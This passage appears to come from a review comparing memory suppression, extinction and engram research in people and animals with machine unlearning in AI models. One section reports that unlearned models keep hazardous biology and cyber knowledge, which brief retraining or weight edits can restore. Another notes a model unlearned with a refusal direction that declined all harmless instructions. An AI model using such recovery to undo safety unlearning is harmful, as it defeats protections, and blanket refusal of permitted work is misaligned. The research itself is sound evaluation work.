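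Suppressed scenes became much less vivid, and the result was replicated in a second group of 30 people. Reactivation also fell for suppressed scenes but not for baseline scenes, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.03). Both tests used the original objects as cues, so the results could reflect either a weaker link from object to scene or a weaker memory of the scene itself. An independent probe in the scanner would help distinguish these explanations.

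### What could play the controller?

On the usual account, a reminder prompts the hippocampus to restore the pattern of brain activity that accompanied the original event. When people stop a memory from coming to mind, activity increases in the right prefrontal cortex and decreases in the hippocampus, much as it does when they forget a word on instruction. Researchers take this to mean that the prefrontal cortex interrupts retrieval, much as it helps to stop a movement.

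People's first attempts to stop retrieval often come too late. In one experiment, people reported that the unwanted word came to mind for about 60% of the items the first time they tried to suppress it. These intrusions became much rarer with repeated attempts, and the people who reduced them most also forgot the most. Hippocampal activity fell further when a memory intruded than when it did not, and only the reduction during intrusions predicted later forgetting. Hu, Bergström and colleagues propose that a memory has to start coming back before the brain can weaken it, and that the prefrontal cortex also acts on the sensory areas that hold the memory's details.

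People can also avoid a memory by thinking of something else. Nardo and Anderson report that this causes about as much forgetting as suppressing the memory directly, but that the hippocampus stays active and a region in the left prefrontal cortex is more involved. Two different processes can therefore produce nearly the same score on a memory test.

A language model has no obvious counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. The training program that determines what to suppress during unlearning is not part of the model and does not run when the model later answers questions. Declining a question also leaves the weights unchanged, so repeated refusals don't weaken the model's knowledge. A controller inside the model would have to consist of learned weights that detect a topic and change how the model processes it.

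### Declining to answer and misdirecting hidden states

Developers can train such a response by acting on the model's output. One method treats "I don't know" as the better answer and the true answer as the worse one. Take the probability of declining divided by that of the true answer, and let R be this ratio divided by its value in the original model. The forget term, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write in a slightly different form, is then

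F = (2/β)·log(1 + R^(−β)).

Suppose a model gives the true answer with a probability of 50% and declines with a probability of 0.5%. Training raises the probability of declining to 90% and shrinks all the others in proportion, so the true answer falls to 5%. The ratio of declining to the true answer rises from 0.01 to 18, which makes R 1,800. With β at 1, the loss falls from 1.39 to about 0.001, so the training appears to have worked. But the true answer still has about half of the probability not assigned to declining, as it did before training.

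Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so it could change more than this, but the loss does not require it to. This fits the earlier relearning tests, in which models that had learned to decline questions recovered their answers quickly.

Representation misdirection acts before the model has formed an answer, which makes it more like the interruption of retrieval in the hippocampus. RMU moves the hidden states for forget-set texts towards a random vector. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with a meaningful one. For example, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the hidden states for true and false answers, and used the direction that it relied on. If λ is this direction and h₀ is a text's hidden state in the original model, training moves the new hidden state towards

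h₀ + c·λ,

where c sets the size of the shift. On Zephyr-7B, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 54% to 28%, close to guessing, and made the model more truthful on a separate test. A direction associated with refusal had a more drastic side effect on a Llama model, which then declined all the harmless instructions in a test, compared with 4% before. Misdirection can therefore also teach a model to decline, including on questions that have nothing to do with the forget set.

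Suppression has side effects in people too, though of a different kind. People remember unrelated things less well if they saw them shortly before or after suppressing a memory, an effect researchers call an amnesic shadow.

Dang and colleagues also tried adding the vector while the model was answering, without changing its weights. This is closer to prefrontal control, which acts during retrieval. Adding the vector changed how truthful the model was but did not produce selective unlearning. As they strengthened the vector, scores on WMDP and on general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together. The vector affected every question, whereas people suppress a memory only when a particular reminder appears. Training on separate forget and retain sets can build that distinction into the weights.

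### Masked knowledge

Dang and colleagues accept that their method may hide knowledge instead of erasing it. They tested this in several ways on the biology questions, which the original model answered with 64% accuracy. The table shows the results of two of the tests:

| Vector used in unlearning | After unlearning | After very brief training on the removed topic | After altering the model without further training |
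|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 59% | 63% |
| Truthfulness | 30% | 25% | 63% |
| Positive sentiment | 27% | 29% | 64% |
| Refusal | 26% | 45% | 63% |

With the truthfulness vector, the brief training restored none of the knowledge, but altering the model without further training brought back nearly all of it, as the last column shows. The knowledge was still there, though a developer who ran only the brief training might have concluded that it was gone. Longer training on the removed material or on closely related text also restored all of it. Training on one of the two removed topics, biology and cybersecurity, restored knowledge of the other, which suggests that a single obstacle was blocking both.

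Dang and colleagues found that training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored nothing, but Klochkov found that unrelated training brought back many answers about forgotten news stories. The choice of training text may explain the difference. Dang and colleagues took their articles from the collection used as the retain set, so the model already processed such text much as it had before unlearning. Removing the obstacle would therefore have done little to improve its performance on those articles. Klochkov's further training used question answering, which the obstacle probably made harder.

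### Hidden or replaced images

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tried to distinguish hidden from replaced knowledge in image generators. They took models that had unlearned an object, retrained them on a few pictures of it, and calculated the share of the lost performance that returned:

(after retraining − after unlearning) / (original − after unlearning).

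| Unlearning method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| SalUn | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| ED | 52% | 51% | 17% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| SH | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Polowczyk and colleagues call the loss short-term forgetting if recovery is quick and long-term forgetting if it is slow. These names are confusing, because short-term memory in psychology lasts only seconds. Their distinction is closer to the one between accessibility and availability. They suggest that in short-term forgetting, the model still has the visual features of a parachute but the word no longer activates them, while in long-term forgetting, something else has replaced those features.

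The grouping depends on the concept as well as the method. Polowczyk and colleagues placed SalUn in the long-term group based on a different concept, but parachutes returned more after SalUn than after any other method in the table. They also had no reference model trained without the objects, so a high score does not prove that a memory survived.

A low score also doesn't prove that the content is gone. SH badly damaged ordinary images too, at least in the version for which Polowczyk and colleagues measured general quality. Models unlearned with AdvUnlearn still produced good images, which makes it the better candidate for genuine replacement. But AdvUnlearn changes the part of the system that encodes the prompt, while the retraining adjusted the part that produces the picture. The visual features of a parachute could therefore be intact but unreachable from the altered encoding, which would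 be a blocked link rather than a replacement.

### Suppression as a loss of information

The method that Xu and Strohmer compare with the Think/No-Think experiments minimises

(1 − λ)·C + λ·I,

where C is a cost that falls as the model's output becomes more useful, I measures how much a chosen output reveals about what the model should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. For the removal of individual records, I is zero if nobody can tell from that output whether an input came from the retained data alone or from a mixture that includes the removed records. Xu and Strohmer liken the reduction of I to the way suppression blurs a memory, and they liken the preservation of usefulness to the way recall strengthens other memories.

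The puzzle experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to meeting this standard. On average, suppressed words helped no more than words people had never studied, so the solutions gave no sign that people had learned them. Yet they did help when people tried to remember them. A test can therefore fail to detect a memory that still exists. Xu and Strohmer's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only the output that developers choose to audit. This may be enough for privacy if outsiders can see nothing else, but not if they can train the model further.

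Ordinary recall fits the formula less well. Suppression lowers recall somewhat below the baseline, whereas someone who had never studied the pairs would recall almost none of them. Nothing in the formula corresponds to a controller that interrupts a memory as it starts to return. Xu and Strohmer's experiments use tabular data and images, so they do not test the comparison with people.

### New cues for unlearned models

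Paraphrases and new cues should still retrieve a fact if unlearning has only blocked the link between a question and its answer, but they should also fail if it has weakened the fact itself. Developers could test this with facts about invented authors, using the original question about an author's birthplace, a paraphrase of it, and a task that requires the birthplace without asking for it. They should use only cues that worked on the original model, and test a retrained reference model on the same questions to measure how many answers can be guessed.

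A baseline like Anderson and Green's would also help. Training on the retain set gives a model practice on the facts in it, much as people practiced recalling the green words. Comparing the retain set with the forget set therefore exaggerates the forgetting. Developers could instead leave some of the original facts out of both sets during unlearning and use the model's answers about them as the baseline.

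| Effect of unlearning | Original question | New wording | Task that uses the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks one link | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Teaches the model to decline | Declines | Declines if it recognises the topic | May succeed |
| Disrupts all processing of the topic | Fails | Fails | Fails if it recognises the topic |
| Weakens the fact itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model that unlearned facts in English but still gave them in Hindi script fits the first row. So do the Yonsei team's models, which supplied forgotten names when given the start of the answer.

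The last two rows are much harder to tell apart. The misdirected models in Dang and colleagues' study gave mostly wrong answers on the removed topics, although they retained nearly all of the knowledge. Such a model might fail with every paraphrase, because each one would mention the topic and trigger the same disruption. Failure with a new cue is therefore only weak evidence that a fact is gone, while success is good evidence that it is still available, provided that the reference model cannot guess it. To distinguish the last two rows, researchers have to examine the hidden states or intervene in the model directly.

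## Amnesia reversed by stimulating memory cells

A model may fail every question about a fact it still stores, and a mouse may likewise show no sign of a memory whatever reminder it gets. Neuroscientists can also test the mouse by using light to switch on the brain cells that were active when it formed the memory. In several kinds of amnesia, this brings back a response that natural cues no longer trigger.

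### Labelling cells and switching them on

The physical trace of a memory is called an engram. According to *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023), researchers usually call a cell an engram cell if it meets at least two of four criteria: it was active during learning, it changed lastingly as a result, it becomes active again during recall, and recall depends on it or can be triggered by it.

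Highly active neurons switch on a gene called c-fos. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* describes how researchers use this to label neurons in genetically modified mice. When a neuron in these mice switches on c-fos, it also makes a protein called tTA, which can activate an added gene for a channel that opens in blue light and makes the neuron fire. The antibiotic doxycycline, given in the mice's food, blocks tTA. Researchers withdraw it before training so that neurons active during training acquire the channel, then give it again so that few others do. The mice often go without the drug for a day or more, so neurons that were active for unrelated reasons can also be labeled.

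### A memory that a drug seemed to have prevented

In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT used this method on mice with amnesia. Mice that are shocked in a box later freeze when they return to it. For such a memory to last, neurons normally have to make new proteins soon after learning, as part of a process called consolidation. The researchers labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Immediately after the shocks, they injected eight mice with anisomycin, which blocks protein production, and ten with salt water. They measured how much of the time the mice froze.

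| Day after training | Test | Salt water | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box where the shocks occurred | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different box, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 | Different box, light on | Froze | Froze about as much |
| 3 | Box where the shocks occurred | Froze | Froze less |

The light evoked fear in mice that the original box hardly frightened. The next day, the box still did not bring back the fear, so the light had not cured the amnesia.

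Light alone did not make mice freeze. Mice that had labelled memories of the box but had never been shocked there did not react to the light. In another control, the researchers silenced a different part of the hippocampus during training so that the mice could not form the memory properly, and light later evoked no fear.

The experiment depended on the dose of anisomycin because the light-sensitive channel is itself a protein that neurons have to make after training. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, a moderate dose prevented the connections between neurons from strengthening but still let the neurons make the channel.

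In the mice given salt water, labelled cells had stronger incoming connections than their neighbours, and more of the small spines on which neurons receive signals. Anisomycin removed both differences, but labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next region than to unlabelled ones. Ryan and colleagues therefore proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while the extra strength lets natural cues retrieve it.

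### Memories lost in infancy

Amnesia caused by a drug might differ from ordinary forgetting. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), Power, Stewart and colleagues tested whether those memories survive. Mice trained at 17 days old feared the box a day later but not after eight days, whereas adults still feared it after eight days.

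The researchers labelled the cells that were active in infant mice during training, then stimulated those cells with light when the mice were 63 days old. The light made the mice freeze in an unfamiliar box. It did not make mice freeze if they had visited the training box as infants without receiving shocks, although the researchers had labelled just as many of their cells.

Power and colleagues then tried to restore natural access to an infant memory. In adult mice, they stimulated cells that had been active when the mice visited one box as infants, while giving the mice shocks in another box. The mice later froze in the box from infancy but not in a third box. They had learned the fear as adults but connected it to their infant memory of the box, whose sight and smell could again evoke a response.

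Adult mice also forget. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* reports that mice recognised an object one day after seeing it but not two weeks after, by which time their engram cells had fewer and smaller spines. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice that had been trained briefly could not tell a day later which of two objects had moved. When light stimulated the labelled pathway, they explored the moved object more.

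### Reminders and silent traces in flies

Reminders can sometimes bring back a forgotten memory, as stimulating memory cells with light can. Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026), in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, exposed fruit flies to one odour for a minute while giving them 12 shocks, and then to another odour without shocks. The flies initially avoided the first odour, but not a day later. The researchers then returned them to the training chamber and gave them the first odour two or three times without shocks. An hour later the flies avoided it again, as strongly as they had originally. Flies that had smelled both odours without shocks did not start avoiding either one after the same reminders.

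Reminders still worked a week after training, but only if the chamber had the same lighting and floor as before.

Presenting a cue without shocks normally causes extinction, so this recovery may seem surprising. Yang and colleagues suggest that extinction requires an active memory. If the fly can no longer express the memory, the same experience may restore it.

They also found where the memory might have been. Immediately after training, a neuron that promotes approach responded less to the odour that had been paired with shocks. This active trace disappeared within two hours. By six hours, a different pair of neurons, which do not normally make flies approach or avoid anything, responded less to the odour. Reminders at that point restored the active trace, and this silent trace disappeared.

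When Yang and colleagues presented the other odour as a reminder, the flies began to avoid it, although it had never been paired with a shock. A new odour did not have this effect. The reminders relied on something the flies had learned in training, but the memory they brought back was partly false.

### Can stimulation create the behaviour it reveals?

Yang and colleagues also blocked the silent neurons in untrained flies while the flies smelled an odour. An hour later, the flies avoided that odour as if they had learned to fear it. An experimenter who applied this treatment only to trained flies could mistake the new behaviour for a recovered memory.

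Mice can acquire false memories too. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers activated an old engram while presenting new stimuli, so that the animal linked the two. This can make a mouse fear a harmless box. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that such an experiment worked with cells in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1, another part of the hippocampus.

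*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports that light stimulation helped mice recognise a familiar mouse in a test two days later, when the light was off. The study suggests that the stimulation may act like a learning event, so even without a new shock, the lasting improvement might not come from the old trace alone.

Light is also an unnatural signal, because it drives many labelled neurons in a rhythm the experimenter chooses. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, recorded from CA1 while stimulating labelled cells. Unlabelled cells also changed their firing, and pairs of cells kept their usual relationships instead of following the light's pattern. This partly answers the worry that the activity is wholly artificial, but the effect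 evidently spreads beyond the labelled cells. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* also cautions that selective activation of the engram cannot fully explain the benefits of stimulation.

The best controls stimulate an equal number of cells that were active at a different time. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, researchers used a faster labelling method to mark cells active at particular moments of training. Stimulating the labelled cells with light made mice freeze if the cells had been active during the shocks or while the mouse was freezing. Stimulating cells that had been active before the shocks or while the mouse was moving about did not, although the number of labelled cells was similar.

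These controls make it unlikely that light alone produces the fear, but they don't show that the mouse remembers what happened to it. Freezing is a simple response, and the cells might trigger fear without the mouse recalling the box.

### Which physical change holds the memory?

Ryan and colleagues concluded that strengthened connections are not essential for storing memories. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), which studied mice that had learned to fear a tone. *Synapse-specific plasticity governs the identity of overlapping memory traces* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes three groups of mice, given salt solution, anisomycin, or anisomycin with a second compound. Anisomycin alone caused partial amnesia, and stimulating the memory cells with light still made the mice freeze.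 The combination caused complete amnesia, and the mice no longer froze in response to the light.

The same team taught mice to fear two tones, and many of the same cells stored both memories. According to Japan's science and technology agency, JST (2018), weakening the connections specific to one tone erased the fear of that tone and left the fear of the other intact. If the same cells stored both memories, the memories must have differed in the cells' connections.

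The two results might be compatible if some strengthening survived the moderate dose in Ryan and colleagues' experiment. Their mice still froze a little in the original box, so the amnesia was incomplete. But if stimulation fails to recover a memory, that doesn't prove the memory was erased either. Power and colleagues found that light recovered infant memories from CA1 when it flashed four times a second but not twenty.

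Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, rejects both views and doubts that stronger connections hold memories. By analogy, exercise makes a muscle grow, and stimulating the muscle may reproduce a movement, but the muscle does not store the movement. On this account, anisomycin changes the animal's internal state during learning, and the memory is hard to retrieve once that state has passed. The main evidence is that giving the drug again shortly before the test can bring the memory back. Drug-induced amnesia would then be a failure of cues, much like renewal.

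### Reading hidden states with a linear probe

Developers can intervene in a model much as neuroscientists intervene in the brain with light. For instance, Palit and colleagues restored many lost facts by removing a single direction from the changes in the weights. Developers can also examine the hidden states directly, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained separately from the model.

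To look for an author's birthplace, researchers give the model a question about the author and record a hidden state h. The probe calculates a score for every possible city c,

s_c = w_c·h + b_c,

and chooses the city with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, w_c and b_c, and leaves the model unchanged. If researchers train the probe on 150 authors and it then finds the birthplaces of 50 others, information about those birthplaces was probably in the hidden states.

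A probe can also learn from its own training the information it seems to find in the model. A hidden state may contain about 4,000 numbers, so a probe trained on 200 authors can usually fit any list of 200 cities, even a random one. Its success with those same authors would show nothing about the model. Rewording the questions does not solve this problem, because the probe may have learned to recognise each author and match each one to a city.

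Researchers can check for this by training an identical probe on swapped birthplaces, much as Nelson rearranged number-noun pairs. Suppose the first probe gets 90% of the true birthplaces right when the questions are reworded, and the second gets 85% of the swapped ones. Nearly all of the first probe's success could then come from its own training. If the second probe got only 30%, that would be much better evidence of a trace in the model.

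A name may hint at a birthplace, so comparison with a retrained reference model provides another check. Song and colleagues made this comparison in their audit of unlearned models. The reference model serves the same purpose as mice that received no shocks, because it has had most of the same experience except the part in question.

Developers can also choose an intervention without using the forgotten answers. If the model then names 100 birthplaces correctly, with 20 equally likely cities for each, it has given about 430 bits of information that the intervention didn't contain, so the answers must have been in the model. This is stronger evidence of a surviving memory than a mouse's freezing, which is a single response that many kinds of stimulation might produce.

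Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model can use it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues detected the silent memory trace in flies that behaved as if they had forgotten.

### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

A probe tests for particular information, whereas similarity measures compare hidden states more generally. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* uses several such measures. Researchers give the same texts to the original and the unlearned model and record the hidden states. At each layer, each model's hidden states form a cloud of points. One measure compares the directions in which the two clouds are most spread out. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Another measures how far the centre of the cloud has moved.

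A third, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the relationships between texts. Let K_ij be the dot product of the hidden states for texts i and j in the original model, after subtracting the average hidden state, and let L_ij be the same for the unlearned model. In its simplest form,

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum covers all pairs of texts. Suppose two texts have hidden states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which unlearning turns into (0, 1) and (0, −1). The main direction has turned by 90 degrees, so the first measure is zero. But the texts are still opposites, so CKA is 1. High similarity does not prove that a given fact has survived, because a model could lose one birthplace and keep almost everything else.

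*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* calls a model's forgetting reversible if brief further training restores the forgotten material, and catastrophic if performance on the retained material also collapses. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

After a single unlearning request, the models' forgetting was usually reversible and not catastrophic. With gradient ascent, their hidden states barely changed. The study suggests that a small change near a model's output can greatly reduce its accuracy while leaving the earlier layers almost intact.

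The damage was greater when a model with six billion weights received 100 requests in a row to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Researchers then trained the model on all the forgotten material. The table shows its accuracy on this material for two learning rates, one six times the other. Its original accuracy was 78.9%.

| Method | Higher rate, unlearned | Higher rate, relearned | Lower rate, unlearned | Lower rate, relearned |
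|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| GradDiff | 9.7% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 81.2% |
| Training on random labels | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 80.8% |

Accuracy after unlearning predicted recovery poorly. The two models unlearned with random labels both got almost nothing right, but only one recovered. With GradDiff, only the model with lower accuracy after unlearning recovered. Accuracy on the retained material did not distinguish the models either, because it had fallen below 4% in all four.

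The hidden states were a clearer warning sign, at least for gradient ascent. The study measured how far their centre moved, averaged across layers. Before relearning, this distance was about 133 at the higher learning rate and 12 at the lower one. Relearning reduced it to 105 and 1.4, respectively.

The study came closest to the developers' goal with a version of GradDiff that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while accuracy on the retained material fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. But this was a much weaker test, because the model relearned from half of the retain set rather than from the forgotten material. The centre in this model had moved by about 12, almost exactly as far as in the model that recovered completely. The distance therefore cannot predict recovery unless we also consider what the model relearns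 from.

### Do internal traces predict savings?

If fast relearning comes from traces that survive inside a model, measurements of those traces should predict savings better than output accuracy does. The comparison between learning rates gives this some support, but the learning rate alone would have predicted the outcome just as well. The large distances also occurred in models that had lost nearly all their abilities, so they may reflect general damage rather than whether particular facts survived.

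Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured internal change differently. For each weight i, they calculated how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss on a set of texts:

F_i = average over the texts of (∂loss/∂w_i)².

They then compared the list of these values before and after unlearning,

shift = |F_before − F_after| / |F_before|.

If two weights have sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 1 afterwards, the shift is 3/5, or 60%. The shift measures how the model would respond to further training on the texts, without extracting any fact from its hidden states.

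The researchers applied 11 unlearning methods to the same eight-billion-weight Llama model, briefly retrained each version, and recorded how much accuracy on the WMDP questions returned. Versions with a larger shift on the forgotten topics tended to recover more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orderings were identical).

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, models that changed more recovered less. The results probably conflict because the studies compared different models. Three of the 11 methods hardly changed the model and removed almost nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Five clearly changed the model on the forgotten topics but changed it little on general text, and these models regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The other three also disrupted the model on general text, and their models regained about one point at most.

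Ataee and Triantafillou argue that the shift contains information about later relearning that a single accuracy score lacks. Their figures suggest that accuracy was often informative too, since the accuracy lost under RMU and a variant called Adaptive-RMU predicted the recovery almost exactly. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions by 55%, to roughly the 25% expected from guessing, so the original score must have been about 56%. RMU's 48% reduction was therefore a loss of about 27 percentage points, and relearning restored 27. Adaptive-RMU lost about 30 points and regained 30.

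That rule fails for the collapsed models, which lost at least as much and regained almost nothing. But their accuracy on general questions had also dropped sharply, so a developer could have spotted the collapse without examining the models' internals. Eleven versions of one model are too few to establish that the internal measure would add much to the two accuracy scores combined.

Neither study strictly measured savings, because neither gave a retrained reference model the same training. A better test would compare unlearned models that answer equally badly. It would use a probe to measure how much more each one retains than the reference model, then check whether the models with stronger traces relearn faster.

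The closest existing result goes against the prediction. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes a network in which savings were already shrinking when a simple classifier still detected almost no loss.

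## Attempts to change the stored memory itself

Extinction and suppression mostly leave the old memory in place, and so do most unlearning methods. Some researchers have tried to change the memory itself, so that little or nothing remains to come back. In animals and people, they have intervened just after retrieval or changed the learner's experience in small steps. In neural networks, they have partly randomised the weights, moved them further from their original values, or aimed unlearning at parts of the hidden states that retraining restores slowly.

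### Interfering with a memory after retrieval

Neuroscientists long assumed that drugs that block protein synthesis, such as anisomycin, could disrupt a memory only soon after training, before it had consolidated. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported that retrieving a consolidated memory makes it vulnerable again. They paired a tone with a shock once, played the tone alone a day later, and immediately infused anisomycin into the rats' amygdala, a brain region essential for learning fear. The next day, these rats froze much less when they heard the tone than rats that had received an inactive solution.

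Anisomycin did not have this effect when rats heard no reminder, or when the infusion came six hours after it. It did work when the reminder came two weeks after training. Nader and colleagues concluded that retrieval opens a memory to change for a few hours, and that the memory then needs new proteins to become stable again, a process called reconsolidation. Gisquet-Verrier's objection to other studies of drug-induced amnesia applies here too, because the rats may have linked the memory to the drugged state and been unable to retrieve it later.

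In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues tried to use the same window without a drug. Their rats learned to fear a tone from three shocks. A day later, they heard the tone once without a shock and then, after a break, went through ordinary extinction. A month later, the fear had not returned in rats whose break lasted ten minutes or an hour, but it came back in those whose break lasted six hours or a day. Ordinary extinction also consists of tones without shocks, so the successful treatment differed from it only in the pause after the first trial.

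In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same effect in people. Sixty-five volunteers learned that a coloured square could precede a mild shock to the wrist. On the second day, some saw the square ten minutes before extinction, some saw it six hours before, and some had no reminder. On the third day, sweating in response to the square returned in the last two groups but not in the first. When 19 of the volunteers came back about a year later, the researchers still found a difference between the groups.

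### Failed replications

Laura Luyten and Tom Beckers repeated the rat experiment in 2017, after publicly registering their plan, and found no benefit from the reminder. In 2020, Beckers, Anastasia Chalkia and others reported a registered replication in people, and again the reminder did not prevent the return of fear. They also reanalysed Schiller's data and concluded that the published result depended on which participants her team had excluded.

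*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* describes another replication. In the original experiment, Schiller's team gave 18 people two threatening cues and reminded them of only one. The new study measured sweating in 68 people and pupil size in 66, which gave it an 85% chance of detecting a halving of the fear memory. Responses to both cues returned, with no difference between them. Schiller's team had tested each cue separately and had not reported a direct comparison. A significant return of fear for one cue but not the other does not show that the cues differ.

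The study also shows how much the exclusion rules matter. The original team had left out people who did not clearly learn or extinguish the fear. Under the same rules, the new study would have kept only 22 of the 68 people in its analysis of sweating.

These failures concern extinction after a reminder, not Nader's experiment with anisomycin. Supporters can reply that the effect needs particular conditions, such as a reminder surprising enough to unsettle the memory but too short to begin extinguishing it. Until they specify those conditions in advance and obtain the effect reliably, extinction after a reminder is not an established way of changing a memory.

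### Removing the shocks gradually

Monfils also worked on a method that does not depend on a time window. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) proposed that ordinary extinction fails because the shocks that have always followed the tone stop so abruptly that the rat treats this as a new situation instead of correcting what it knew about the old one.

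Rats learned to fear a tone paired with three shocks, then heard it 24 times the next day. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received them on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, with increasing gaps between shocks. A third group received five shocks in roughly the reverse pattern, on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

In one experiment, 47 rats were tested for fear a month later. In the other, 32 rats received two shocks without the tone and were tested the next day. The table shows the percentage of time the rats spent freezing during the tone.

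| Group | End of extinction | A month later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Fear returned least in the gradual group, even though it had received five more shocks than the standard group. The reverse group had received as many shocks as the gradual group, so the difference between those two groups shows that the order of the shocks mattered.

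The result is much clearer for reinstatement than for spontaneous recovery. Over a month, freezing in the standard group rose by only four percentage points, so there was little recovery to prevent. In the second experiment, the gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so part of the difference between the groups was in their fear of the box.

The gradual and reverse groups in the first experiment were more afraid than the standard group the day after extinction. In *Corrigendum* (2021), Gershman, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that freezing rose overnight in both groups, which their original analysis missed. They point out that this rise would have worked against their prediction. But if gradual extinction simply weakened the old memory, it is not obvious why fear should rise after a day and then fall over the next month. The four harmless tones in the next-day test may have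 contributed to the later fall.

### When does a change mean a new situation?

The experiment is based on the theory that animals group their experiences by latent causes, which are hidden states of the world that explain what they observe. On this theory, a rat has to judge from the tones and shocks whether the cause that produced the shocks is still at work or a new one has taken over. If it decides the old cause is still at work, it corrects what it has learned about that cause; otherwise, it starts a separate memory and leaves the old one as it was.

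Bayes' rule gives the probability of a new cause after a run of events:

P(new) = p·N / (p·N + (1 − p)·O).

Here p is the probability of a new cause before these events, N is the probability of the events under a new cause, and O is their probability under the old one.

Suppose that the rat expects a shock after 90% of tones under the old cause, has no idea what to expect under a new one (50%), and gives a new cause a 10% chance at the start. The first three tones of each schedule then lead to different conclusions:

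| Schedule | First three tones | O | N | P(new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no shock, no shock, no shock | 0.001 | 0.125 | 93% |
| Gradual | shock, no shock, shock | 0.081 | 0.125 | 15% |
| Reverse | shock, no shock, no shock | 0.009 | 0.125 | 61% |

After the gradual schedule, the rat concludes that the old cause is probably still active and lowers its estimate of how often that cause produces shocks. This makes the next, longer gap less surprising. The fourth and fifth tones come without a shock, and the sixth comes with one. The probability of a new cause again starts at 10%. If the rat's estimate has dropped to 70%, these three trials raise that probability to only 18%. If the estimate had stayed at 90%, they would raise it to 61%.

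In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a larger error always produces more learning about the tone. In latent-cause theory, a large error that persists can protect the old memory, because the animal infers a new cause and learns about that instead. *The computational nature of memory modification* also applies the theory to Monfils's reminder. The pause after a single tone gives the rat time to attribute that tone to the old cause and adjust it, so the extinction trials that follow seem less like a new situation. This explains the original result, but it doesn't show that the effect is real, and other laboratories have not found it.

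### Further tests of gradual extinction

An earlier experiment with rabbits had reduced the strength of the unpleasant stimulus step by step, instead of its frequency, and the response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggested that the steps may have felt abrupt to the rabbits. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) had more success with this approach in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*. They trained rats with 0.8-milliamp shocks, then reduced the current to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three days before stopping the shocks.

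Fear showed less spontaneous recovery after gradual extinction than after standard extinction in their first and fourth experiments, and less reinstatement in their second and third. The second, third and fourth experiments included both tests, but in each the difference on the other test was not significant. Such variation is unsurprising with only eight rats in most groups, but it makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

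Control rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order were not protected against reinstatement. Control rats whose shocks dropped straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps were not protected against spontaneous recovery, so the benefit does not come from learning that the shock has become mild. Both findings fit the theory, since a scrambled order and a sudden drop each produce large errors.

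In two further experiments, Kennedy and colleagues carried out extinction in a different box from training or waited three weeks before starting it, and the gradual procedure instead led to more fear later than the standard one did. The latent-cause model they were testing did not predict this, because in that model only surprises about the shock can create a new cause. A more general version, in which a new place or a long gap also counts as evidence of a new situation, fits better.

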